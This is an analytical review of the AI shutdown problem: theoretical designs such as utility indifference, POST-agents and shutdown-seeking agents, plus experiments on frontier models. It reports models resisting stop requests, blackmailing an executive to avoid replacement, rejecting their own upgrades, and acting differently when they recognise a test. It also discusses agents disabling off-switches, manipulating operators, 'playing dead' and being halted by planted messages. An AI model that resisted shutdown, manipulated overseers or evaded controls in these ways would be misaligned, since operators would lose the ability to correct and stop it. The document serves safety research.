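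*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews the conditions under which the result holds. The agent needs well-calibrated doubts about its goal and a human whose decisions reveal what that goal should be. It must also have no better way to learn this. Otherwise, it might disable the switch, read the human's email to find out what they want, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that an agent may be unsure what its instructions require but certain of the rule for working it out. Their example is an agent told to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. A designer would have to make the agent uncertain about the rule too, and nobody has a general method for that.

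The off-switch game supports a good reply to part of this. An agent can be certain of its goal and still value oversight if it expects people to catch its mistakes. For example, a painting robot that knows exactly which car to paint benefits from a supervisor who notices that it has loaded the wrong colour. Clark accepts this point and restricts the argument of *The Veto Variable* to agents that expect no such benefit.

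It is unclear whether existing systems do see it. Clark points out that ordinary training doesn't give a model explicit uncertainty about its objective, but that training on human feedback consists largely of people correcting the model's errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, treats the shutdown problem as a version of this kind of game. As the title indicates, they think uncertainty must be combined with other changes to how the agent ranks outcomes.

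### Do the theorems describe real agents?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers the narrower question of whether it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Philosophers often cite the shutdown problem to argue that people couldn't just switch such an agent off. Thorstad argues that existing arguments don't establish this.

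One objection is that an agent may have several goals. Staying on helps it paint cars, but it may also value respecting its owner's wishes. If it loses 2 points for disobeying the owner and gains 1.5 for protecting the power supply, it leaves the switch alone. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that the agent cares only about results.

Thornley doubts that developers could rely on training an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button. They can't yet predict or explain the behaviour of trained systems well, and "tampering with the button" is a complicated idea to teach. The aversion would have to cover every form of tampering and be strong enough to outweigh every temptation. A bounded objective helps make it strong enough. If the whole job is worth at most 10 points, an aversion worth 11 always wins, whereas no fixed aversion is sure to outweigh an unlimited score.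 But bounding the objective doesn't help the aversion cover every form of tampering, and Soares and colleagues warn that a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods outside the designer's definition.

Thorstad also distinguishes resisting shutdown in at least one situation from resisting it when doing so would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would hinder most goals, including painting cars for customers, so an agent could block a needless interruption and still accept one that prevents a catastrophe. Experiments in which agents resist shutdown during harmless tasks don't show whether those agents would also resist when the result would be catastrophic.

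This is a fair criticism of arguments about extinction, but it is less reassuring for a company that needs its off switch for ordinary emergencies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not threaten humanity's survival, but their operator still needed to stop them. An agent may also fail to realise that its actions are dangerous, and the person trying to shut it down may be the only one who knows.

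Thorstad's most interesting objection is that an agent's preferences can be conditional on whether it has been asked to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Thornley's theorem describes the agent's preferences before anybody has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier stage at which a human can request a shutdown. The request is evidence that something may be wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a direct reason to comply.

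Suppose a job is worth 10 points if it goes well, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that continuing will cause 100 points of damage. It expects to score 8.9 by continuing. If an urgent request raises its estimate of that chance to 20%, its expected score falls to −12, and it prefers to shut down. The theorem still applies, but the agent now has a reason to help with the shutdown.

How much the request changes the agent's mind depends on its opinion of the people making it. According to Clark, operators may step in because of legal liability, commercial pressure or politics as well as real danger. If the agent thinks most requests are made for reasons other than danger, its estimate of the chance of damage might rise only to 3%. It would then expect 6.7 points from continuing, so it would carry on.

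Another difficulty is that an agent that would obey a request to stop could still act beforehand to make sure the request never comes, for example by keeping bad news out of its progress reports. Thorstad's version of the problem forbids this, but a preference for obeying requests doesn't by itself prevent it.

Thorstad also criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about how a trained agent would act in a new situation. They assumed the agent was equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training. If the new situation has many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on.

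Thorstad replies that training teaches general lessons. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need a separate lesson about stealing an unattended albino snake, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour new ones. He is right that the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible, but training can also teach the wrong general lesson. An agent rewarded thousands of times for getting round obstacles might treat a shutdown order as another obstacle, so the result depends on what developers train the agent to do.

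### The cost of a human veto

Clark starts with how much an agent stands to lose from a human veto. If people will veto the agent's plan with probability v, and a veto would lose it L points, the possibility of a veto reduces its expected score by vL points. For example, an agent that expects 100 points without interference would expect 92 if it had a 10% chance of losing 80.

The agent can accept that loss. It can also try to make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or take the veto away from them. Clark compares each of these with compliance. Leaving out side effects, the net gain is

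qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where q is the chance of success, Δ the part of the loss recovered, c the cost of trying and p the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention. The last bracket is the loss from a provoked intervention, d′, minus the ordinary expected loss, d.

Clark gives no figures, but an illustration shows that the risk of provoking the operators matters most. Suppose a campaign to influence them has a 30% chance of recovering 4 points, uses up 0.5 points, and would lose the agent 90 points if it provoked them to intervene. Before counting that risk, the agent gains 0.7 points. Each percentage point of risk takes away 0.82, so the campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of provoking an intervention is below about 0.85%. On these numbers, a monitor with even a modest chance of catching the campaign would deter it.

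A benevolent objective doesn't necessarily remove an agent's incentive to resist being stopped. An agent that adds up everyone's welfare has no reason to remove humanity, but it may have a reason to manipulate its overseers. If they make up one in a million of the people whose welfare it counts, harming all of them lowers its score by roughly a millionth at most. Clark's calculation assumes that the agent simply sums individual welfare, that manipulation harms only the overseers, and that oversight has no value in correcting the agent's mistakes. The calculation fails if the agent's goal treats the overseers' freedom to decide as a fixed constraint.

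The argument also has a limit that favours bounded objectives. Clark concedes that a satisficing or otherwise bounded agent "may never price the veto at all", and nor may an agent that looks only a short way ahead. Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, and its ordinary plan works 99.9% of the time when uninterrupted. If people interrupt 3% of jobs, the plan still succeeds about 97% of the time, so the agent can accept it and ignore the switch. If they interrupt 10%, success falls to about 90%, and the agent has to look for another plan, which might include disabling the switch.

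Designers can prevent this by measuring success only over jobs that nobody interrupts, though a plan that includes tampering could still pass the threshold.

Clark also concedes that a well-behaved agent has little to gain from stopping people from intervening, because it gives them little cause to do so. If the chance of interruption is 0.1%, even a completely effective way to block the switch would save at most 0.1% of the value at stake. But that chance rises sharply once people discover a fault, and an agent that learns of the discovery before it is interrupted has both a motive to block the switch and some time to do it.

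Clark tested whether current models could derive the argument themselves by giving eight of them its premises in abstract form and asking what followed. Six models derived the full argument, including a reason to make intervention less likely or less effective, in most of their ten attempts. However, the premises included the most disputed claim, that oversight has no corrective value, and the test didn't measure whether any model would act on the conclusion.

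### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The simplest design rewards the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues show that the reward must exactly match the value of the agent's job. If the job is worth 10 points and shutdown is worth 4, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A reward of 10 removes both motives, but only until the value of the job changes.

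A method called utility indifference, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment continually. After a press, the agent receives

shutdown score + expected job score without a press − expected shutdown score after a press

On average, the last two terms raise or lower the shutdown score to match the score the agent would have received by continuing. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any of its expected score to change the chance that the button is pressed.

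The same proof reveals a flaw in the design. The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up anything to keep the button working either. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it has no reason to spend even a minute making the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

The compensation can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss has an expected score of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its expected score without a press is 10. The formula gives it the same score after a press. It therefore builds the arm, even though shutting down on tails doesn't make heads more likely. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead arrange to do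 damage whenever its work goes badly, so that people press the button.

### Agents that ignore how long they run

Thornley's preferred design drops the second theorem's assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. People often can't do this. For example, someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a pianist doesn't usually choose law because it comes with an extra £100. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra £100 would make them choose law. Thornley calls the absence of any ranking a preferential gap.

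A POST-agent (short for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) has such a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. For example, it prefers painting eight cars in a day to painting seven, but has no preference between either of those and painting four cars before a shutdown at noon.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator will stop the agent at noon. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by spending an hour tampering with the stop button.

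| Choice | Cars if stopped at noon | Cars if running until evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Spend an hour disabling it | 3 | 7 | 6.6 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses the option with the best average result, so it disables the button. The POST-agent is meant to compare the options separately for each length of day. Tampering would mean one fewer painted car whether the day is short or long, so it keeps painting.

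This reasoning holds only if tampering has some disadvantage for the agent. If the agent could disable the button without any disadvantage, the choices would be equally good at both lengths, and it might pick either. A slight aversion to tampering would break the tie. Unlike the aversion that Thornley considers unreliable, this one wouldn't have to outweigh the benefits of a longer life, because the agent ignores those benefits, but it would still have to apply to the right actions.

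Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested a training method for this design in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for varying the length of their games while collecting as many coins as possible in each.

The researchers measured the agent's neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the same length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both. The same paper extends the work to language models. A coin-collecting grid leaves out most of what makes shutdown difficult, including operators whom the agent could mislead.

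Thorstad's main criticism is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares its results only with those possible in games of the same length. Thorstad likens this to arguing that you should never pay your taxes, since you would be richer without paying whether or not you went to jail. That argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

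A painting robot with these preferences might neglect to recharge its battery, because recharging takes an hour and makes a longer day more likely, just as disabling the button does. Designers could reduce the problem by counting only operator-ordered shutdowns as shutdowns and treating a flat battery as an ordinary failure, but the agent would then have to tell the two kinds of event apart.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning. The design also looks better for bounded work than in Thorstad's example. If the operator sets the hours and keeps the robot charged, the agent rarely needs to extend its own running time, so it loses little by ignoring that option. Agents that have to keep themselves going for months lose the most, and people most need to be able to stop those agents.

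### Agents whose goal is to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. Designers would put an obstacle between the agent and its shutdown button, and remove the obstacle when the agent has done enough useful work. The forum post *Self-shutdown AI* contains a similar idea.

In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the shutdown button is in a safe that can be opened only by breaking a code. An agent that can't break codes has to work in exchange for being shut down. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off. The agent's goal of being shut down therefore acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, and the agent has a strong reason to trigger it.

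The design also avoids the endless checking that affects other bounded goals, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything. The agent could still take excessive precautions beforehand to make sure the shutdown works.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the agent a second goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it can't reach the shutdown button. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, software enclosures that limit what it can affect. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an agent that gets out of it finds a shutdown button. The outer one is as strong as possible. To detect unrestricted internet access, for example, designers could set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits. To detect the ability to manipulate people, they could provide puzzles about what other people believe, and make them easier than manipulating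 a real operator.

The evidence for these designs is theoretical, and neither Goldstein and Robinson nor Conitzer reports experiments. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that if every moment of running has a negative reward and shutdown has a reward of zero, an ideal agent that knows its environment shuts down as soon as it can. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna describe such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, because it switches itself off instead of working (*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, 2024).

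Gunter and colleagues also asked whether an agent that shuts down in testing would still do so after a small change in its surroundings. They proved that near-optimal agents will still shut down, with at most a slight delay, provided that they can't "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. A test that checks only whether the agent is inactive could fail to distinguish this state from shutdown.

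The main danger is that an agent whose goal is to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. If it has to work for 40 hours before anyone presses its button, it might get shut down in one hour by threatening the operator instead. Because the misbehaviour ends in a shutdown, Goldstein and Robinson regard it as a fault in the environment that designers can correct before trying again. They also suggest using a slow shutdown to deter threats. If a threat led to 50 hours at very low computing power before the agent was switched off, 40 hours of honest work would be the quicker route to shutdown.

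The slow shutdown conflicts with the purpose of an emergency stop because it requires operators to leave a misbehaving system partly running when they would normally want to cut it off at once. The deterrent also works only if the agent believes the operators will hold back. They probably won't once it is doing real damage, and a capable agent could predict that.

Giving an agent the goal of being shut down can fail in other ways. The agent might seek shutdown by destroying the building it runs in. If it regards its copies as part of itself, it might try to destroy those too, wherever they are. Training could teach it to value pressing the shutdown button instead of being off, and it would then gain by disconnecting the button and pressing it repeatedly. If it expects only a temporary shutdown, it may set up defences first so that nobody can make the shutdown permanent.

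The agent may also neglect its work and spend its time looking for a way to switch itself off. Conitzer thinks designers can make further attempts so unpromising that the agent soon gives up and turns to its task. But people might come to depend on an agent that works reliably for years, and it might then solve the puzzle and switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an agent will either solve immediately or never solve.

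Conitzer also sets out four conditions that a proof of safety would need. First, for every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test a system that falls between the two levels, but a sudden jump in ability could skip that range. Third, that system must press the button immediately, which imperfect training could prevent. Fourth, developers must then stop building more capable systems, but people may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and turn the system back on.

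## What models do when told to stop

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and interrupted them partway through with a notice that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when their instructions covered the maths but didn't mention shutdown. When the user's message also told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally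 any other instruction".

### Clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. In 2025 they built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues used.

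| Conditions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No instruction about shutdown, but the notice comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

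The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently to accept the shutdown, when the test required it to ask for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of conditions, in 500 runs each.

BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a small independent check on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Schlatter and colleagues' wording, compared with 23.4% in the original experiment. It never resisted with the DeepMind wording. No failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

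Given these results, the models tested probably don't have a strong drive to survive. The results are less reassuring about shutdown in practice, because an operator has to get the wording right before the emergency. Schlatter and colleagues also tried to write clear instructions, and theirs worked less well. BlueDot notes that in those experiments an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message, which is the opposite of what many developers would expect.

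Thorstad gives four reasons for not generalising from Schlatter and colleagues' study. It is a single study of a single task. Carrying on with the maths would have harmed nobody. Clearer wording can remove the effect. And most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky. However, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance only in runs with an instruction to comply. Without one, three models from two companies resisted about nine times in ten.

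### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, met the objection about a single task by turning recordings of ordinary work into shutdown tests. They cut a recording off at some point, add a message ordering the agent to stop, and give the result to the model under test. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check who sent the request. A reply is non-compliant if it postpones, refuses or issues more commands for the task. (The test blocks the commands, so none of them takes effect.)

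The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands; and SWE-chat, a set of sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and tested seven models with six messages at ten points in each one, for a total of 63,000 tests.

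One message was a plain "stop now". The others included a reason or a source: an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure that required the computing power, a signal from a scheduler, the cancellation of the task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers often limit how many an agent may use.

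Overall, non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The first three columns of figures below show these rates by model. The last two count every Terminal-Bench reply in which the model did not stop, first when it could check the sender and then when it could not.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | No stop, with check | No stop, without check |
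|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

The no-stop figures are higher because they include replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, often empty or in the wrong format. Biyani and colleagues don't count these as non-compliance, which is reasonable in a study of resistance. Someone who needs the agent off would count them as failures. By that measure, about 10% of stop requests failed in Terminal-Bench and about 3% in each of the other settings.

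In SWE-chat, about 70% of non-compliant replies openly postponed or refused the shutdown, but on the two benchmarks most simply issued the next command. A monitor that looked only for refusals would therefore have missed most of the agents that carried on in the benchmarks.

A model's results in one setting poorly predicted its results in another. Qwen's rate was thirteen times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, and DeepSeek did worse than Qwen on SWE-bench but much better in SWE-chat. The settings also differed in reply format and scoring rules, so the kind of work may not explain all of the difference.

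A side experiment tested 19 models on 50 SWE-bench tasks, using only the plain "stop now" message and giving the models no way to check who sent it. Fifteen models carried on in 10% of tasks or fewer, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5, which always stopped. But Anthropic's Sonnet 5 carried on in 44% of tasks, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about others from the same company.

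### Checking who sent the request

If an agent obeys any message saying "stop", anyone who can put text in its input can stop it, but if it distrusts such messages, it may ignore its own operator. *ShutdownMod* handles this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check with a matching public key.

For each test, a program outside the agent's workspace creates a pair of keys and signs the stop request together with the task's identifier and the time. Before the interruption, the agent's instructions give it a short fingerprint of the operator's public key. If the agent asks for a check, the program reports whether the signature matches. The agent must still decide whether to stop. Stopping without checking also counts as compliance.

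Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same six messages with no signature, giving each model about 300 requests per benchmark. Without the check, every model had higher non-compliance on at least one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's rate was 0% with the check and 23.0% without it. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted silent or malformed replies as non-compliant in the earlier runs but not in the main ones. If every reply other than a stop is counted as non-compliant in both sets of runs, Fable 5's rates are 6.1% with the check and 23.0% without it. Six of the seven models still did worse without the check. DeepSeek did much better without it. The extra procedure may have confused it, since a fifth of its replies with the check registered no decision.

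Models can also make the opposite mistake and stop for a message that has no authority. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt message in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, and the agents had no way to check a signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 of these requests, and Qwen stopped for none. They observe that the models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were the easiest to stop with planted ones.

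Part of this pattern arises because the genuine requests used all six wordings, while the planted ones used only the overseer's wording. The table compares results for the same wording on the same benchmark.

| Model | Stopped for the genuine message | Stopped for the planted message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% |
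| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% |

On this evidence, the trade-off exists but is far from strict. Fable 5, DeepSeek and Kimi could usually tell an order in the conversation from the same sentence in a data file, even without a signature, but Gemini mostly couldn't. Each model was tested on only 32 planted requests, so the smaller differences mean little.

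The main runs don't test how well the signature check protects against forgery, because every request in them was genuine. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped for nearly all of them but checked the signatures on only 7% to 23%, depending on the setting. It got one of the best scores, but a model that stops without checking would also stop for a convincing fake. It might be safer for the software around the agent to check each signature first and pass on only genuine requests, rather than leave the decision to check to the model.

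### Unfinished work and other stated reasons

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to label the reason that each non-compliant reply gave. Each reply got one label.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
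| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| The request is a deadline | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Other | 8% | 9% | 17% |

Some of this non-compliance is clearly a mistake. In nearly half the non-compliant replies to the plain "stop now" message in SWE-chat, the model accepted the order but chose the option for postponing it. The agent would keep running, but its operator could probably fix the problem by renaming the option.

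Suspicion mostly affected Qwen on Terminal-Bench, where it failed to comply 27% of the time when the message was about a production failure. Its overall non-compliance rate there fell from 22% for requests near the start of a recording to 3% for those near the end, largely because fewer replies questioned whether the request was genuine. When Qwen doubted a request, it rarely used the available signature check, which would have shown whether the request was genuine.

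Non-compliance is harder to fix when a model has unfinished work. In one test, Kimi checked whether a scheduled shutdown was genuine, received confirmation that it was, and still postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last tenth, and claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common.

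The results for the cancellation message also suggest that unfinished work contributes to non-compliance. The message ended with the same order to stop as most of the others, but it also said that nobody would use the agent's changes. It produced the lowest non-compliance in all three settings. This evidence is not conclusive, because the messages differed in other ways too.

In the runs without a signature check, the token-budget warning had the highest non-compliance rate, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 failed to stop for 70% of these warnings on Terminal-Bench, which accounts for about half of its failures there. The message told the agent to stop immediately, but it also implied that 5% of the budget was left. In one case, Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

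This reading may be less common than the example suggests. In the main runs, the labelling model found it in only 14% of the non-compliant replies to the budget warning on SWE-bench, and in 4% and 5% in the other two settings. Many replies included no reason, so some models may have hurried without their replies showing it. An operator who wants an agent to stop would still do better to leave the remaining budget out of the message.

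### Replacement scenarios and tests that models recognise

The best-known shutdown experiments are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025. Sixteen models each played an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the honest ways of objecting, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in actual use.

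In its experiment, Anthropic varied whether the assistant faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. Some models misbehaved with either factor alone, but none did when both were absent. When the assistant faced only the threat of replacement, its successor was better at the job and had the same priorities, so concern for the company's work gave the assistant little reason to object.

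Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, with no blackmail. That could reflect better training, but a model may also behave well because it recognises the test. According to Haiku 4.5's system card (the report a developer publishes on a new model), quoted in Willison (2025), the model often remarked during an expanded set of these scenarios that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results because it didn't trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

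In the 2025 experiments, Claude also misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was being tested. In September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Recorded sessions may help with this problem. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored above 0.9 out of 1 even before the stop request. Adding the request raised the score for SWE-chat sessions from 0.43 to 0.79. However, both models tended to give high scores, even to transcripts from genuine use, which averaged 0.81.

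The judges' scores don't show whether the models recognised that they were being tested. If such recognition were the main reason for good behaviour, we would expect more refusals to stop in SWE-chat than on the benchmarks, but four of the seven models never refused in SWE-chat. This is mildly reassuring about those four, although each test also included unusual instructions about how to respond to a shutdown.

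### Confusion, persistence or a wish to survive

A model that keeps working after a stop request may be confused about what the request means or who sent it. It may understand the request but put the task first. Or it may value its own continued operation apart from any task. If the model is confused, clear instructions and proof of who sent them should clear up the confusion. If it values its own operation, its resistance can be expected to continue after the task is over and to be stronger when the shutdown is permanent.

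Confusion explains much of the data, including the suspicious replies and the agents that selected the wrong option. It can't easily explain why an agent would confirm that the request is genuine and then keep working to finish its task. Agents failed to comply after a successful check in only about 0.2% of all requests on SWE-bench, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.8% in SWE-chat, and in some of the SWE-chat cases the agent had selected the wrong option.

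The two DeepMind controls are the most useful evidence on whether models want to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always accepted shutdown, both after they had finished the maths and when they had clear instructions and a warning that they would be wiped. A strong wish to survive should have shown up in at least one of these conditions, but a weak one might not have, because a model could value staying on and still give more weight to an explicit order.

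*ShutdownMod* can't add much here. Its labels for stated reasons don't include a wish to survive, so a reply that expressed one would probably be labelled "other". The models had only the goals set by their tasks, and Biyani and colleagues note that goals acquired in training might produce more resistance. The tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that had misled its operator into never sending one would pass.

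Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to measure self-preservation without asking models about it. They showed a model the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better candidate to replace it, and asked whether to make the change. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate. They measured how often it rejected the upgrade in the first role but recommended it in the second, given the same scores.

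Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. GPT-5.2-Chat did it in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Models in the first role often cited switching costs that they dismissed in the second. For one version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering, the rate fell from 33% to 17% when the prompt described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the system in use, and to 20% when the prompt said "This is an evaluation". Recognising a test can therefore lower the rate too.

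The pattern looks like self-preservation, but it could also come from role-playing. A person who had to argue first for the old supplier and then for the new one would probably contradict themselves too. Migliarini and colleagues compared the answers with those the same models gave in a neutral role, and found that the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement when they played the system in use. That is evidence against simple role-playing, though it doesn't establish a motive. The test ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't measure whether any model would refuse to stop.

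A low score can also mislead. When Migliarini and colleagues used real model names and published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with worse results. This may be excessive deference, which would help in a legitimate shutdown but could also lead the model to comply with a forged request.

Even when a model argues for its own survival, its stated reasons are a weak guide to its goals. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, these models cited practical losses such as accumulated context and unfinished work. An agent whose only goal was to complete its task could give much the same reasons. Asking both agents to stop after the task was complete would be a better way to tell them apart.

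The distinction matters to the operator mainly because it affects the remedy. Better wording and signatures address confusion, and saving partial work gives a task-focused agent less reason to continue. But task persistence can still cause harm even if the agent has no wish to survive, since it could conclude in each new job that staying on would help.

All these rates apply to particular versions of the models. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for ordinary-looking training data that causes unexpected behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. They optimised datasets of only about 150 examples each on a small model, but many of the datasets also affected other models. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data picked out a behaviour it caused only 63% of the time, when guessing would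 have given 50%. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use should therefore repeat the shutdown tests afterwards, even if the new training data has nothing to do with shutdown.

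## Where a running system can be switched off

An operator can stop an agent that ignores a shutdown message by taking away something it needs, such as its passwords, its chips or its electricity. But these resources often belong to different companies, and most are shared with other users.

Feldgoise and colleagues sort AI kill switches by "intervention level", from the physical infrastructure up to the software and network connections through which a system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out a stop and may be neither the AI system's developer nor its owner. Stops at every level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network company can block one address or thousands, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

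Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer, or the company using the system, monitors it.
2. The developer or cloud provider revokes its credentials or disconnects it from the network.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility.
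6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity.

Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive step. The table below lists the layers where a system can be stopped, including the chip, which is not a separate step. The speeds are rough estimates and assume the owner has already decided to act.

| Layer | Who controls it | What stops | What keeps running | Speed | Who else is hurt |
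|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | Cloud provider, company using the agent | One agent or customer | Agents with other credentials | Seconds to an hour | Almost nobody |
| Served model | Developer | Every use of the developer's service | Copies that customers hold | Minutes | All the model's users |
| Chip (proposed) | Whoever issues its licence | Work on that chip | Work on chips without the switch | Minutes to days | Others sharing the chip |
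| Data centre | Building operator | Everything in the building | Copies at other sites | Minutes to hours | Every tenant |
| Network link | Network companies, building operator | Contact with the outside | Computing inside the building | Minutes for each link | Everyone using the link |
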